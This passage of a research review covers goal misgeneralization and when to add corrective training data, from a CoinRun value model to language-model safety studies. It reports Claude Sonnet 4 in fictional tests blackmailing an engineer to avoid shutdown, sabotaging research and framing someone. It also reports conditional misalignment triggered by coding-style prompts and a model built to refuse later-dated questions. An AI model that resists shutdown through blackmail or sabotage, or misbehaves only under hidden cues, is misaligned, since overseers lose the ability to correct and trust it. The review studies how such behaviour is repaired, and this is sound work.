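The formula divides the shortfall equally among the object's features. Geometrically, it moves *w* to the nearest point where the object's value equals the target, so training in several stages is a series of projections. The full version also lets some features gain value faster than others and training on one feature affect the value of another. In the fitted model, the cross shape had a strength of 8.9 and the colour black only 1.6.

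### The coin and the wall in the model

The simplest version can illustrate late augmentation in CoinRun. Suppose the target is 1 and the only features are "coin" and "wall", which both start at 0. The two occur together in ordinary levels, so training gives each a value of 0.5. An agent that already valued walls at 1 would learn nothing about coins from these levels, because the total would already equal the target. This is an extreme form of the interference in the red diamond example.

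If the designer now adds levels that have a coin but no wall, the coin's value rises to 1. The wall's value stays at 0.5 because the formula changes only the values of objects that are present.

If the level has a wall somewhere else, the wall acts as a distractor. Training then changes the values in the direction

- (1 − P_goal)·φ_goal − P_distractor·φ_distractor

where the two probabilities are how often the agent goes to the goal and to the distractor. The second term lowers the wall's value, and it does so faster if the agent often goes there. The table follows these equations until training stops. Its last column gives the chance of choosing the coin, assuming the agent goes to one of the two.

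| Training | Value of wall | Value of coin | Chooses the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the wall | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Coin at the wall, then coin with no wall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 62% |
| Coin at the wall, then coin and wall apart | −0.12 | 1.64 | 85% |
| Coin and wall apart from the start | −0.60 | 1.44 | 88% |

In this example, late augmentation works almost as well as early augmentation if the new levels contain the proxy and going to it earns no reward. But the calculation assumes that training continues until the values stop changing. The size of each training step also depends on how often the agent reaches the goal, so an agent that almost never touches the coin would improve very slowly.

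Some evidence supports the method's predictions about distractors. Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained without distractors, and its average error on agents trained with them was 0.15, compared with 0.37 for assuming that every outcome was equally likely. On the full set of agents, a version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well (0.153 against 0.151), while a version that considered only the last stage did worse (0.204). The order of training therefore explained little of the overall variation in preferences, which is encouraging for late repair. But order mattered more when the two goals shared a feature, and a goal and its proxy always occur together in the original training. The researchers also used only one random seed per training sequence and one type of network.

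### Late training that copies the old behaviour

In other games research, late augmentation sometimes worked best. Ko and Ok (2021), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cropped or recoloured game images without changing the correct action. They trained each agent to respond to the altered images as it had responded to the originals. Augmenting throughout training worked best in one game, while augmenting only at the end worked best in another. Agents tended to lose the benefit if augmentation stopped early in training. Across seven games, including CoinRun, recolouring at the end improved scores on unfamiliar backgrounds slightly more than recolouring throughout.

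These results concern skill. The method would not repair a misgeneralized goal, because it preserves the agent's existing choices. A CoinRun agent that runs to the wall would learn to do so whatever the background.

### How far a repair spreads

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied how widely a correction generalizes. In fictional tests, the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers mainly attribute this behavior to gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools, so it is not a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

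Training the model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the tests, with responses in which the AI behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data of this kind to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so a designer who looked only at the original tests would have overestimated the improvement.

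A different dataset, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, achieved about the same result on the tests with 3 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 85 million. The model trained on it also did best in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

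These datasets differed in how they were made as well as in breadth. For the advice examples, a model revised each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The quality of the responses may therefore have mattered as much as their variety.

The experiment closest to counterfactual augmentation kept the users' requests the same but added descriptions of tools the requests did not need, along with more varied background instructions. Models trained on a mix that included these cases improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas, even though the dilemmas involved using tools and the training never required it. Because the researchers changed the tools and the instructions together, the result does not show which change helped. All of this evidence comes from one company testing its own models.

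### Repairs that depend on context

A repair can also work in ordinary tests but fail when something in the prompt resembles the original training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) started with models trained to write insecure code, which can also make them misbehave on unrelated questions. They then trained one of these models, GPT-4o, on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. Afterwards it almost never misbehaved on standard questions. When a prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, it misbehaved 0.41% of the time, which is rare but about ten times the rate without that request.

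Adding good data from the start did not prevent the problem. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversations, GPT-4o misbehaved in fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard questions but in 22% with the Python prompt. Adding good data early can therefore fail if the good examples come from a different context, because a model can fit both kinds of data by behaving badly only when a prompt resembles a coding task. The comparison does not show that adding good data later is better, because the amounts of data differed.

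A counterfactual dataset would instead pair the same coding requests with secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used secure code only in a control group, so they did not test such a dataset as a repair. They also used supervised training on examples of bad behaviour, not reinforcement learning with a correct reward. They cite similar evidence from a reinforcement learning study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which found that safety training on chats removed misbehaviour in chat tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

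Later training may change which behaviour a model shows without removing the others. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model that refused questions labelled with later years. Training it on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions fixed its behaviour on each year in turn, but its accuracy on 2027 questions remained at 0%. The result shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't establish that it is common.

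### Choosing when to add data, and how much variety

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added safety data to a small language model's initial training from the beginning, after 20% of it or after 60%. A later start often gave the safest model with ordinary text generation, but starting at the beginning worked best with a method that steers the model away from harmful text as it writes. An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so the experiment does not separate the effect of timing from that of amount.

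Designers can also add data at more than one stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding examples of good AI behaviour to initial training complemented later safety training.

For a designer who wants to correct a proxy, the evidence supports some choices more strongly than others.

| Advice | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Test a repaired model in other subjects and with cues from its original training | Fairly strong | Nobody can list every relevant cue |
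| If the proxy is known, include distinguishing cases from the start | Moderate | The direct comparison with late repair used one artificial proxy, and some games needed a share of about 10% |
| Use varied repair data, with reasons as well as correct behaviour | Moderate for language models | One company's results, in which variety and quality changed together |
| In a late repair, keep the proxy present but unrewarded | Weak | Mainly a prediction from a simple model of maze agents |

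A designer can also look for proxies during training. Mishra and colleagues regularly tested their models on shuffled questions and saw the preference for A develop at different times in different models. A designer who saw this could add shuffled questions while the model still sometimes chose other letters, or go back to a copy saved before the preference appeared. Either should reduce the exploration problem, but the experiment tested repairs only after biased training had finished.
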